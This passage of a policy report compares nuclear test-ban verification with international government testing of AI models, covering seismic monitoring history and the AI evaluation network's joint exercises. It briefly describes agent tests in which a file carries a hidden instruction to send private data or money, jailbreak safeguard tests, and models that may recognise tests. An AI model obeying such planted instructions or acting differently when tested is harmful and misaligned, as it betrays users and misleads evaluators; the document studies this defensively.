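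*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the Soviet Union wanted to settle the number of inspections on political grounds, while the West wanted technical criteria to trigger them automatically. In 1960 the United States accepted a yearly quota. It proposed inspecting about 30 percent of unexplained events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union, which American officials thought would be enough to deter cheating. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. American officials also disagreed among themselves. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, gave his own figure as six when official policy was ten.

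Seismology could inform the choice between seven and three inspections but could not settle it. In 1962 American data suggested that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 15 unexplained events a year above the size then under discussion. Suppose there were 12, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Seven inspections would have a 58 percent chance of catching it, and three would have a 25 percent chance. Seismologists could not say whether a 25 percent risk of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether Washington would accept a 42 percent chance of missing a test. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and applies this lesson to AI.

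The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Nuclear-armed states carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a full ban even if the two sides had resolved their dispute over the number of inspections.

### How wrong the experts were

In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure was about zero.

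This error mattered far more than whether there were seven inspections or three. Seven random inspections among 100 unexplained events would catch a single secret test only 7 percent of the time. Three would be plenty if almost no earthquakes were left unexplained, because a secret test would then stand out.

Seismologists had relied on the first movement of the fastest wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion should push the ground up at every station, while an earthquake should pull it down at some of them, but background noise often hid the first movement. In the 1960s researchers found a better method, which was to compare the fast waves with the surface waves. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong fast waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. The discovery came too late for the 1963 negotiations.

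Some of the doubts were justified. Seismologists placed a 1961 American test in New Mexico about 130 km underground, when it was really at 350 metres. The criteria the Soviet Union had proposed would have classified it as an earthquake. American physicists also showed that a large enough cavity could muffle an explosion, although digging one in secret would be much harder than the theory suggested.

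Expensive research settled many of these arguments. Before 1960, the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. By 1970, it had spent about $450 million on a programme to detect underground tests, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic institute by three of its scientists, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. The head of Amodo put total spending on AI verification technology at under £15 million. Current judgements about which AI checks are feasible therefore rest on very little research, and could prove too pessimistic, as Romney's did, or too optimistic.

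### Norwegian rock and a Swedish committee

Norway's bedrock was well suited to recording Soviet nuclear tests, so in 1968 the Norwegian and US governments agreed that the United States would pay to build and run a large seismic array in south-eastern Norway. An array is a group of seismometers whose signals a computer adds together, so that faint tremors stand out from the noise. This one had 22 clusters of seismometers spread over 110 km.

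The array depended on American funding, and the Americans had a strong interest in what it found. But the agreement allowed anyone to share the data, so scientists elsewhere could check the conclusions. The Americans could also change their plans, and in 1976 they decided to shrink the array. Norwegian and American scientists then developed a much smaller type, a few kilometres across, to detect events up to 3,000 km away. The first one opened in 1985, and other countries copied the design.

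Sweden's defence research agency has made its own seismic measurements since the 1960s (Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic, *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*). But the country's most important contribution was organisational. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, two young researchers at the agency, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. They proposed a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Sweden took the idea to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

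### Twenty years of trials

The Group brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs and from countries such as India, Egypt and Sweden. Its task was to specify which stations a global monitoring system would use, how they would exchange data, and what the data centres would do with it. Governments could postpone the argument over how much uncertainty to accept.

The scientists first agreed on a common format. Each station would report when a wave arrived and how strong it was, and would send the full recording only if another country asked for it. In the late 1970s the reports travelled by telex at about 80 bits a second, and every participant could see all of them. The Group then ran three worldwide trials.

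| Trial | What countries exchanged | Where they analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly short reports on each signal | Experimental centres in several countries |
| 1991 | Short reports and full recordings | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data, eventually from over 200 facilities | One prototype centre in Arlington |

Participation grew slowly. A Conference on Disarmament document on the second trial lists 32 countries, including China, Iran, Kenya and Zambia, whose experts had shared national research with the Group. More than 50 countries took part in the third trial.

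In these trials, the scientists could test the whole system every day without anyone setting off a bomb, because about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or greater occur each year. AI verifiers have no natural supply of practice cases and have to stage them, as they now do in hostile tests on a few racks of chips.

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, and negotiations on a full ban began in 1994. The negotiators relied heavily on the Group's work, and the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. According to North and Stead, a permanent centre in Vienna took over from the prototype centre on 20 February 2000.

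Much of the Group's history comes from its own members, who have reason to stress its importance. Ringdal (1996), its scientific secretary for all twenty years, gave it much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's verification methods. The dates support the more modest claim that the Group's third trial was already running when governments were ready to agree. The Group did not bring about the treaty, which was not possible until the Cold War ended.

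### Every member gets the data

The treaty provides for 337 facilities, known together as the International Monitoring System. They include seismic stations, sensors that detect the sound of explosions in the oceans and the air, and equipment that samples the air for radioactive material. By November 2021 the organisation in Vienna had certified 303 of them. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty is not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries required, including the United States, China and Russia, but the system operates anyway.

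The staff in Vienna collect and process the data but do not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. The member states decide that. They receive the data and can combine it with their own intelligence. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff make such assessments.

A country therefore needs its own experts to make full use of the system. Norway's seismic institute has people on duty around the clock and gives its government more detailed assessments than the Vienna staff are allowed to provide. Finland's foreign ministry is the main funder of similar work there, according to the University of Helsinki's *Nuclear test monitoring*. A government without such experts gets the same data but has to ask another government what it means. A country without AI testers would have the same problem with a full set of British test results.

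Under this arrangement, small states do not have to accept a superpower's account or an international official's verdict, but a government can also ignore evidence it dislikes. Good monitoring does not ensure political support either. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Woo and Hoell's *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* identifies concerns about verification as a key reason.

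### France's satellite agency

In 1978 France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency, which would have given all countries access to the kind of images that the United States and the Soviet Union used to watch each other. UN experts reported in 1981 that the plan was technically feasible. The agency would have started by interpreting images from other countries' satellites, then built its own ground stations, and finally launched its own satellites.

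Both superpowers opposed the idea because they had little reason to give up an advantage in intelligence or to help others photograph their forces. The plan was especially vulnerable to their opposition because, in its first stage, the agency would have needed images from countries that had satellites. Nobody ever set up the agency, but France launched its own civilian observation satellite in 1986 and sold the pictures. Other countries could then buy some of what the agency would have given them, though they still had to find their own analysts.

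The seismologists had an easier start because Norway could record Soviet explosions from its own territory without Soviet permission, and each new station improved the network. A government that tests an open-weight model is in a similar position. A government that wants to test an unreleased American model faces the same problem as the satellite agency, because the country it wants to check controls the evidence.

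### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Seismic data show that an explosion took place but reveal little about how to build the bomb. Dismantling a warhead is harder to check, because inspectors who look inside could learn its design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states make nuclear weapons, so Britain could not simply show a warhead to Norwegian inspectors.

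Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. They developed an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from a sealed container, compares it with agreed criteria for weapons plutonium, and shows inspectors only a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise the countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a fictional nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

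The host worries that the device secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a green light. The two countries therefore designed it together and kept the electronics simple. Building several copies also helps, because the inspectors can choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. But a green light shows only that the container holds the right kind of plutonium, which need not come from a warhead. An exercise between friendly countries also gives little evidence of how the method would work against a government determined to cheat.

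VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in verification, has sought support for a new group of scientific experts on nuclear disarmament, modelled on the seismologists' group (VERTIC, 2019).

AI researchers have tried a software version of the information barrier. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks code can be safer than human inspectors, who remember what they see. But he accepts that a major power might defeat the security features in today's AI chips, which are also much harder to inspect than a simple radiation detector.

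### Where the analogy breaks down

The test-ban scientists succeeded because explosions sent a signal across borders, their stations used common standards, everyone could see the data, and they kept working when there was no prospect of a treaty. Their trials also improved the world's earthquake records, which gave them another reason to continue. Common standards and signals that cross borders are hard to reproduce for AI.

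A large training run uses a lot of electricity, but outsiders cannot tell from that what the chips are computing. Rules on AI would also be more complicated than a ban on every nuclear test, under which any explosion the network identifies as nuclear is a violation. Most AI training is legal and would stay legal under most proposals, so inspectors would have to find out how large a run was or what it was for, which would bring them closer to commercial and military secrets. Daley compares AI data centres with the fermenters used in biotechnology, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

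The seismologists could also take twenty years because the physics of explosions did not change. AI developers can replace a model within about three months, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. A standard set of AI tests could be out of date before thirty governments had approved it. Rules for recording settings, sharing transcripts and reporting errors should last longer, so the Group is probably a better model for those rules than for the tests themselves. Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing, which could begin unofficially.

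Governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so they could carry out the treaties they signed. Private companies own most frontier models and much of the computing power, so a government may need new laws before it can promise anyone access to them.

The hardest difference to deal with is that a trained model can be copied, whereas an explosion happens once, in one place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in less than half an hour. Detecting a forbidden training run after it ends may therefore be too late to stop the model from spreading. Test-ban monitors can take days to analyse an explosion and still be useful, but AI monitors would have to raise the alarm during training.

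Harack and Daley both draw on arms control, but they expect different effects from better technology. Harack thinks methods of checking secret data without revealing it could make agreements possible that rivals would otherwise refuse. Daley thinks better analysis could also make rivals more secretive, because each could learn more from any data the other shared. Each side would then share less, leaving more uncertainty and prompting demands for more access. The dispute over inspections supports Daley's concern, but the British and Norwegian exercises show that careful design can at least reduce the problem.

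Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." Some nuclear agreements worked partly because neither superpower could escape destruction in a war. If a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring, however good the technology. This is a strong objection to expecting a treaty between the United States and China, but a weaker one to joint testing by middle powers, which would learn more about the models they use even if no treaty followed.

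## The existing network of government AI evaluators

Seismologists had a permanent group for comparing methods of detecting nuclear tests twenty years before there was a test-ban treaty. The closest equivalent for AI is a network of ten government evaluators, which has run joint tests since 2024. Its members have learned a good deal from each other about how to test models, but each still has to get access to the models on its own.

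### From San Francisco to Seoul

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. That November the US government hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco and became its first chair. The members were, and still are, Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*).

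In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics may also have played a part, since Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

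Britain became Network Coordinator at the same meeting. The role doesn't seem to give it any authority over the other members. Its main task in 2026 was to lead the writing of common guidance, which the network finished in time for its July meeting in Seoul. At the Seoul meeting, members also compared their difficulties in testing agents, and UK AISI says that agents will get particular attention in the next guidance.

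### How the members decide, pay and share

Just before the launch, Adan and colleagues described the network as a gathering of separate bodies, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The launch fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, calls it a "forum" and says the members would discuss its governance at the meeting. The main announcements since then describe no votes or binding obligations. The members publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. In February 2026 they agreed that evaluators should state their uncertainty and report each evaluation separately. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

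Each government seems to pay for its own staff and computing. The launch came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as faked images, but none of it was for joint testing. The United States, Australia and South Korea pledged some of this money through their own agencies, and the rest came from foundations and a fund that AI developers support. Adan and colleagues had suggested joint funding for a secretariat and for members that lacked resources, but the network does not appear to have adopted this.

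Members do not have to share anything with each other, and an obligation to share would be hard to agree on. Adan and colleagues point out that sharing results would save duplicated work and help members who have no access to a model themselves. But a developer may be less willing to let one institute test its model if the results will go to nine other governments, and governments are reluctant to pass on findings about cyberattacks. Testing software, definitions of an incident, and advice on setting up an institute are much easier to share. Canada's institute has since proposed principles for reporting evaluations, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but these do not require anyone to share confidential findings.

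### The joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises, the last of them in two parts.

| Published | Models tested | Participants | Languages | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, Britain and Singapore | 14 in one of the three tests | 3 public benchmarks |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | All members except the US | 10 | About 700 prompts per language |
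| July 2025, leaks and fraud | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | All members except the US | 9 | About 1,500 tasks in total |
| July 2025, cyber | Two open models, unnamed | Britain, the EU and Australia ran it; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse it | Not varied | 2 public benchmarks |

All these models are now old, and the members said each time that they cared more about the methods than the scores. The exercises are still useful evidence of how far competent laboratories can disagree about the same model.

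### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. One of their benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in Britain's and 96.4 percent in the United States'.

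The teams exchanged code and read the transcripts together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the differences in their results to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's output and how long it let that output be. If the software cuts off a correct solution before the last line, the solution counts as wrong. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent after the correction, so a ministry relying on the first figure would have put the model's error rate at 10 percent instead of 4.

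The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This time the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two gave basic ones.

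The scoring method helps to explain why instructions matter so much. SQuAD2.0 uses an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Lake Geneva" and the model replies "northern shore of Lake Geneva", recall is 1 but precision is 2/5, so F1 is 0.57. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible could raise the score without improving its understanding of the text.

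Debugging can fix a parsing error but can't settle which prompt to use, because that depends on what the tester wants to measure. Testers should use the best available prompt to find out the most a model can do, and a plain one to find out what an ordinary user gets. The three institutes concluded that testers should report results for several prompting strategies and record their choices.

The American team tested the model in fourteen languages on the third benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have made the model look weaker in the other languages than it was.

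### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Singapore's institute sent the same prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Another AI model judged the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its judgements.

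Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese. The share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English figure for both models. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking.

Translation affected what the test measured. Some prompts kept their English names or referred to Japanese media figures, so the Telugu versions, for example, were slightly odd requests that no Telugu speaker would have written. Refusals also differed by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt "no", so an automatic search for refusal phrases could miss their refusals. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. A grader has to decide whether that counts as a refusal, and some human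 graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

The results come from a single run in each language, often with only a few graders. They show that English tests do not reliably predict results in other languages, but they are too weak to rank the languages.

### Agents and the judges who grade them

The third exercise moved on to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three situations used in the exercise's part on leaks and fraud. In one, the user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In another, the request is harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In the last, a harmless request carries a risk the user hasn't noticed, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The tools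 were simulated, so the agent could not cause real damage.

The agents passed only about 40 percent of tasks in English, and the two models' best results in any language were about 57 percent and 35 percent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best results in the earlier conversational test were about 99 percent, although that test used different models and topics.

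These figures reflect both safety and skill, because an agent could fail some tasks by being unable to use the tools or by refusing a harmless request. With only 158 tasks per language, a pass rate of 40 percent for one model has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is wide enough to hide most differences between languages.

Using AI models as judges added more uncertainty. One judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans. If all of the first judge's disagreements had been lenient, an agent that really passed 40 percent of tasks would have appeared to pass 63 percent. A government that relied on automatic grading could therefore approve an agent that its own staff would have rejected.

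In the cyber part, the British, European and Australian teams changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Faults in the simulated computers turned up in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, and may have caused some of those failures. Doubling the limit on text from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but newer models make good use of far higher limits.

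Members also work in smaller groups. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) reported a joint test, under more realistic conditions, of whether agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

### The first best-practice document

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) turns many of these lessons into instructions for independent testers. It builds on a draft from NIST and covers automated testing of language models on existing benchmarks. Some of its advice, such as reproducing the developer's scores, matches what CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It also advises testers to begin with small trial runs, check AI judges against human ones, and keep complete logs, including the model version, provider and settings.

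The document also settles part of the argument over SQuAD2.0. It says testers should always score answers in the same way when comparing models, but may vary the prompts and settings depending on whether they want to compare models under the same conditions or find the most each can do. Two institutes could follow this advice and still report scores of 73 and 83 for the same model, but each would have to write down why.

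The most detailed advice is on how to adjust prompts without inflating the model's score. The tester divides the questions into three groups. The first has two to five questions, for trying things out by hand. The second, usually 70 to 80 percent of the total, is for tuning the prompts and settings. The published score comes from the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which the tester must not look at until the tuning is over.

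Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the tester uses 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The tester tries 20 prompts on the tuning questions, and each would get 60 percent of answers right in the long run. If their scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would be expected to score about 68 percent by luck. Publishing that figure would overstate the model's ability by about 8 points. On the 50 unseen questions, the same prompt should score about 60 percent on average. Because different prompts tend to fail on the same questions, the published figure would still overstate the model's ability, but usually by less than 8 points.

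This method makes the result less precise. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. For a test such as ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, the final group would contain only 8 to 12. The document says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the groups matters more. That is sensible, but a tester with a small benchmark may have to give up most of the tuning.

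The document does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, and it leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, and how likely a model is to misbehave. Middle powers had most to worry about in these areas in 2026. It also leaves open what testers with little money should do first, whether cheaper versions of a test are acceptable, and how to detect a model that recognises a test without saying so. Another unsettled question is how to test complete products instead of the models inside them. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that product testing needs more investment, because products are what people use.

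### What a member gets

The network's main benefit is practice in testing models. Australia took part in the February 2025 exercise before it had an institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the Australian participants as researchers from the national science agency, a university and several private organisations. People with that experience can test a downloaded Chinese model competently. Outsiders can read the guidance and use the British and Singaporean testing software for free, but they miss the weekly meetings where other institutes help find mistakes like Singapore's.

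Governments have gained access to unreleased models through separate deals with companies, not through membership in the network. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release on 5 December 2024, according to NIST. The network, then two weeks old, gave its other eight members no right to join the test or see confidential results. Coordinating the network does not guarantee access either. Britain was the coordinator in September 2026, when it got no early access to Mythos 5.1.

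The network has no legal power over developers, and the EU's power to demand documents does not extend to other members. The network also has no role in checking compute. Its joint tests and guidance deal only with how models behave, so a host state cannot use them to find out what a foreign tenant is running.

The network therefore provides some of the expertise needed for independent verification, but very little of the access to models. That expertise may be enough for a country that mostly uses open-weight models. If a country depends on closed American models, membership improves its testers' skills, but the supplier can still stop them from testing those models.

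### American membership and China's absence

The United States gives the network its closest connection to the leading developers and much of its technical guidance. It is also open about what it wants in return. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for US interests.

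A Brazilian or Kenyan official can still use the advice on logs and margins of error, which is sound regardless of who wrote it. The bigger problem is that the network works by consensus, so its members are unlikely to agree on anything the United States opposes, such as a duty to share early findings about American models. Expelling the United States would not solve this, because the network would lose its best-connected member and still have no access. But the second and third exercises took place without American participants, so the other nine members can run joint tests of available models by themselves.

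China has never been a member of the network. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested inviting Chinese researchers and universities as associates or observers instead. China's absence does little harm to tests of its open-weight models, but it is a bigger obstacle to agreeing on what the results mean. The Cold War seismologists' group included scientists from both blocs, so neither side could easily dismiss its methods as the other's invention. Chinese officials had no part in writing NAAIMES's guidance and have no particular reason to accept findings that follow it.

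A rival to this network may also emerge. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. A middle power that uses both American and Chinese models would benefit from evaluation methods that both countries accept, but it may currently have to choose between the two.

### What Kenya's membership shows

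Kenya is the only African member, and its work shows that a state can contribute without a national body that evaluates AI. Schwab and colleagues found no such body there. Kenyan participants wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise and the simulated tools for those tasks, translated material into Kiswahili, graded the answers and helped to analyse the cyber transcripts. Richer members could have paid for a translation, but would have found it harder to judge whether the answers made sense to a Kenyan user. In the second exercise, invented or garbled text was more common in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu than in languages with more training data.

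Kenya might have had a smaller role if the network had adopted the tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed. Only countries with an established institute or equivalent body would have had full voting rights, and those with newer programmes would have joined as associates. The tiers had a practical purpose, because sensitive work requires expertise and good security, but they would have left most poorer states without a vote. Adan and colleagues also suggested that several countries could share a regional institute, which would cost each less than building its own.

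Most poorer countries are not in the network. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the network to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 UN members created. This could give more countries a say in what evaluators measure, though it would not pay for testers or computing. The network's launch funding included $3.8 million from the US aid agency USAID for AI work in its partner countries, but the US government closed that agency in 2025.

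Even Kenya gets less from the joint tests than its work on them might suggest. The published results of the second exercise identify the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but not which scores belong to which, and those of the third do not identify the models at all. A Kenyan ministry choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could not use the scores to find out which was safer in Kiswahili, even though Kenyan experts had graded the answers.

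## How a shared verification network could work

Printing each model's name next to its scores would make the network's joint tests much more useful to Kenya, at almost no cost. Governments that want more could build a collaborative verification network, in which several states share the work, tools, access or results of verification. It could take one of four forms, each requiring more of its members than the last.

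| Design | Who tests | Who sees the findings | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared methods and published results | Each national institute | Everyone, apart from sensitive details | Each government, for its own tests | Any member; developers of closed models |
| Divided testing with mutual recognition | The institutes that specialise in each field | Members get full records, the public gets summaries | Each government, for its speciality | Any member can reject a result; developers of closed models |
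| Joint laboratory | One team with staff from every member | Members, under common secrecy rules | Members, by an agreed formula | Developers, unless members stop buying untested models |
| International body that verifies an agreement | Inspectors, with help from national institutes | Member governments, with secrets removed | Members, through compulsory contributions | States that stay out; members only by breaking the agreement |

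### Shared methods and published results

The ten members of the International Network already share guidance on testing. To make their results comparable, they would also need a standard record for each test and a public place to keep it. The record would include the model's exact version, the settings, the language, the number of trials and failures, and whether the developer could remove anything before publication. A hospital in Nairobi could then look up how a model behaved in Kiswahili, and a tester in Ottawa could repeat the test.

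This arrangement costs little more than the members already spend, and no member has to accept another's conclusions. But it gives them no new access to closed models, and a government that finds something embarrassing about an ally's product can withhold the result. The network could make missing results easier to notice by asking members to register each test before they run it.

### What ten institutes gain by pooling their trials

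By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate. If ten institutes each run 300 clean trials and pool them, the bound drops to 0.1 percent. For a ministry that sends a model 50,000 requests a day, that lowers the upper bound on expected failures from 500 a day to 50.

Pooling trials also helps institutes find rare failures. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, one institute running 300 trials has a 26 percent chance of seeing a failure, while ten institutes running 300 trials each have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one between them.

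These figures hold only if the institutes test the same version. If three of them tested an older version, the other seven together have 2,100 trials and a bound of 0.14 percent.

The test conditions also have to match. Suppose ten institutes each test the model in a different language, and it fails 1 percent of the time in Korean but never in the other nine. Its average failure rate is 0.1 percent, so the pooled bound is correct, but it would mislead a Korean ministry, which can rely only on the 300 Korean trials.

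The trials must also be independent. If all ten institutes ask the same 300 questions, their answers may count as only 300 trials, just as one tester's rewordings of a question may count as one. In less extreme cases, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is how many times the institutes ask each question, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 3,000 trials, ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 545 and the bound is 0.55 percent. The institutes would do better to write different questions of the same kind.

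Finally, every institute has to report its failures. If a model fails 0.3 percent of the time, about four of the ten institutes will see no failures by luck. If only those four publish, readers will see 1,200 clean trials and calculate an upper bound of 0.25 percent, which is below the true rate.

### Dividing the tests and recognising the results

A country that wants to cover cyberattacks, biology, agents, safeguards and its own languages might need five teams. If each team has four specialists, ten countries working separately need 200, or twenty each. If each country instead runs one team and shares its results, the group needs only 40 specialists and still has two teams in each field. The second team can catch the first one's mistakes. Each country would still need somebody who can read the other teams' records, and would probably have to test its own languages.

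A shared network saves money only if members use each other's results. Governments do this in trade through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's safety tests so that manufacturers don't have to repeat them. The closest equivalent in AI is a partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reports that the two governments will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but neither has promised to accept the other's test results.

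Countries in the network would be wise to recognise each other's measurements and let each government reach its own verdict. In the earlier hospital example, a test caught 80 percent of flawed models and wrongly rejected 10 percent of sound ones. Suppose two institutes run such a test independently. A cautious government rejects the model if either test fails, while a more relaxed one rejects it only if both fail. If 5 percent of models are flawed, the two rules are almost equal, with the cautious rule worth 7.5 and the relaxed one 7.6. If 10 percent are flawed, the cautious rule is worth 6.9 and the relaxed one 5.3. Two sensible governments with different views of the risk could therefore make opposite decisions from the same results, and a shared pass mark would force one of them to use a rule that doesn't suit its view. The test-ban monitors in Vienna avoid this problem by sending the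 data to every member and leaving the judgement to them.

### A joint laboratory

Institutes that divide the work would still need access to closed models. A joint laboratory might get it, because a developer would have to deal with only one team. If a proper evaluation takes 20 business days, ten institutes testing one after another would need 200, or more than nine months, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. They could test at the same time, but the developer would then have to support ten teams and trust ten sets of security rules.

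Most existing proposals for joint laboratories are about building AI. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a blueprint by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and institutions in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. It calls for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to develop AI together. A laboratory that only tested models could use the same arrangement with far less computing power.

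Suppose the shared laboratory costs €40 million a year and members pay in proportion to national income. A country with 1 percent of the group's income would pay €400,000, a little less than the cost of the three testers and a lawyer in the earlier budget for a small state. That country would share a far stronger team but lose control over what the team tests first. Capping each member's contribution at perhaps a quarter of the budget would stop the richest member from closing the laboratory by leaving.

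A developer could still refuse to have its model tested. Members could respond by agreeing not to buy a model for public services until the laboratory has tested it. This would be a serious threat from the EU and Japan together, but less so from ten small states. The laboratory would also need a host country and probably American chips, so both the host and the US government could obstruct it. A second site in another member country would reduce the host's power to obstruct testing, but not that of the US.

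### An international body that verifies an agreement

The first three designs are for checking products. An international body would instead check whether states and companies keep their promises about developing AI, so they would have to make those promises before it could start.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an International AI Agency could grow out of the existing institutes. The institutes would first run evaluations and strengthen their network, then develop common safeguards, monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries a reason to join.

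Chips provide the main pressure to comply. Under a separate agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield thinks chips suit this role better than nuclear materials do. Each of the restricted nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to avoid that need. Because the chips are mostly American, middle powers could not impose the plan alone.

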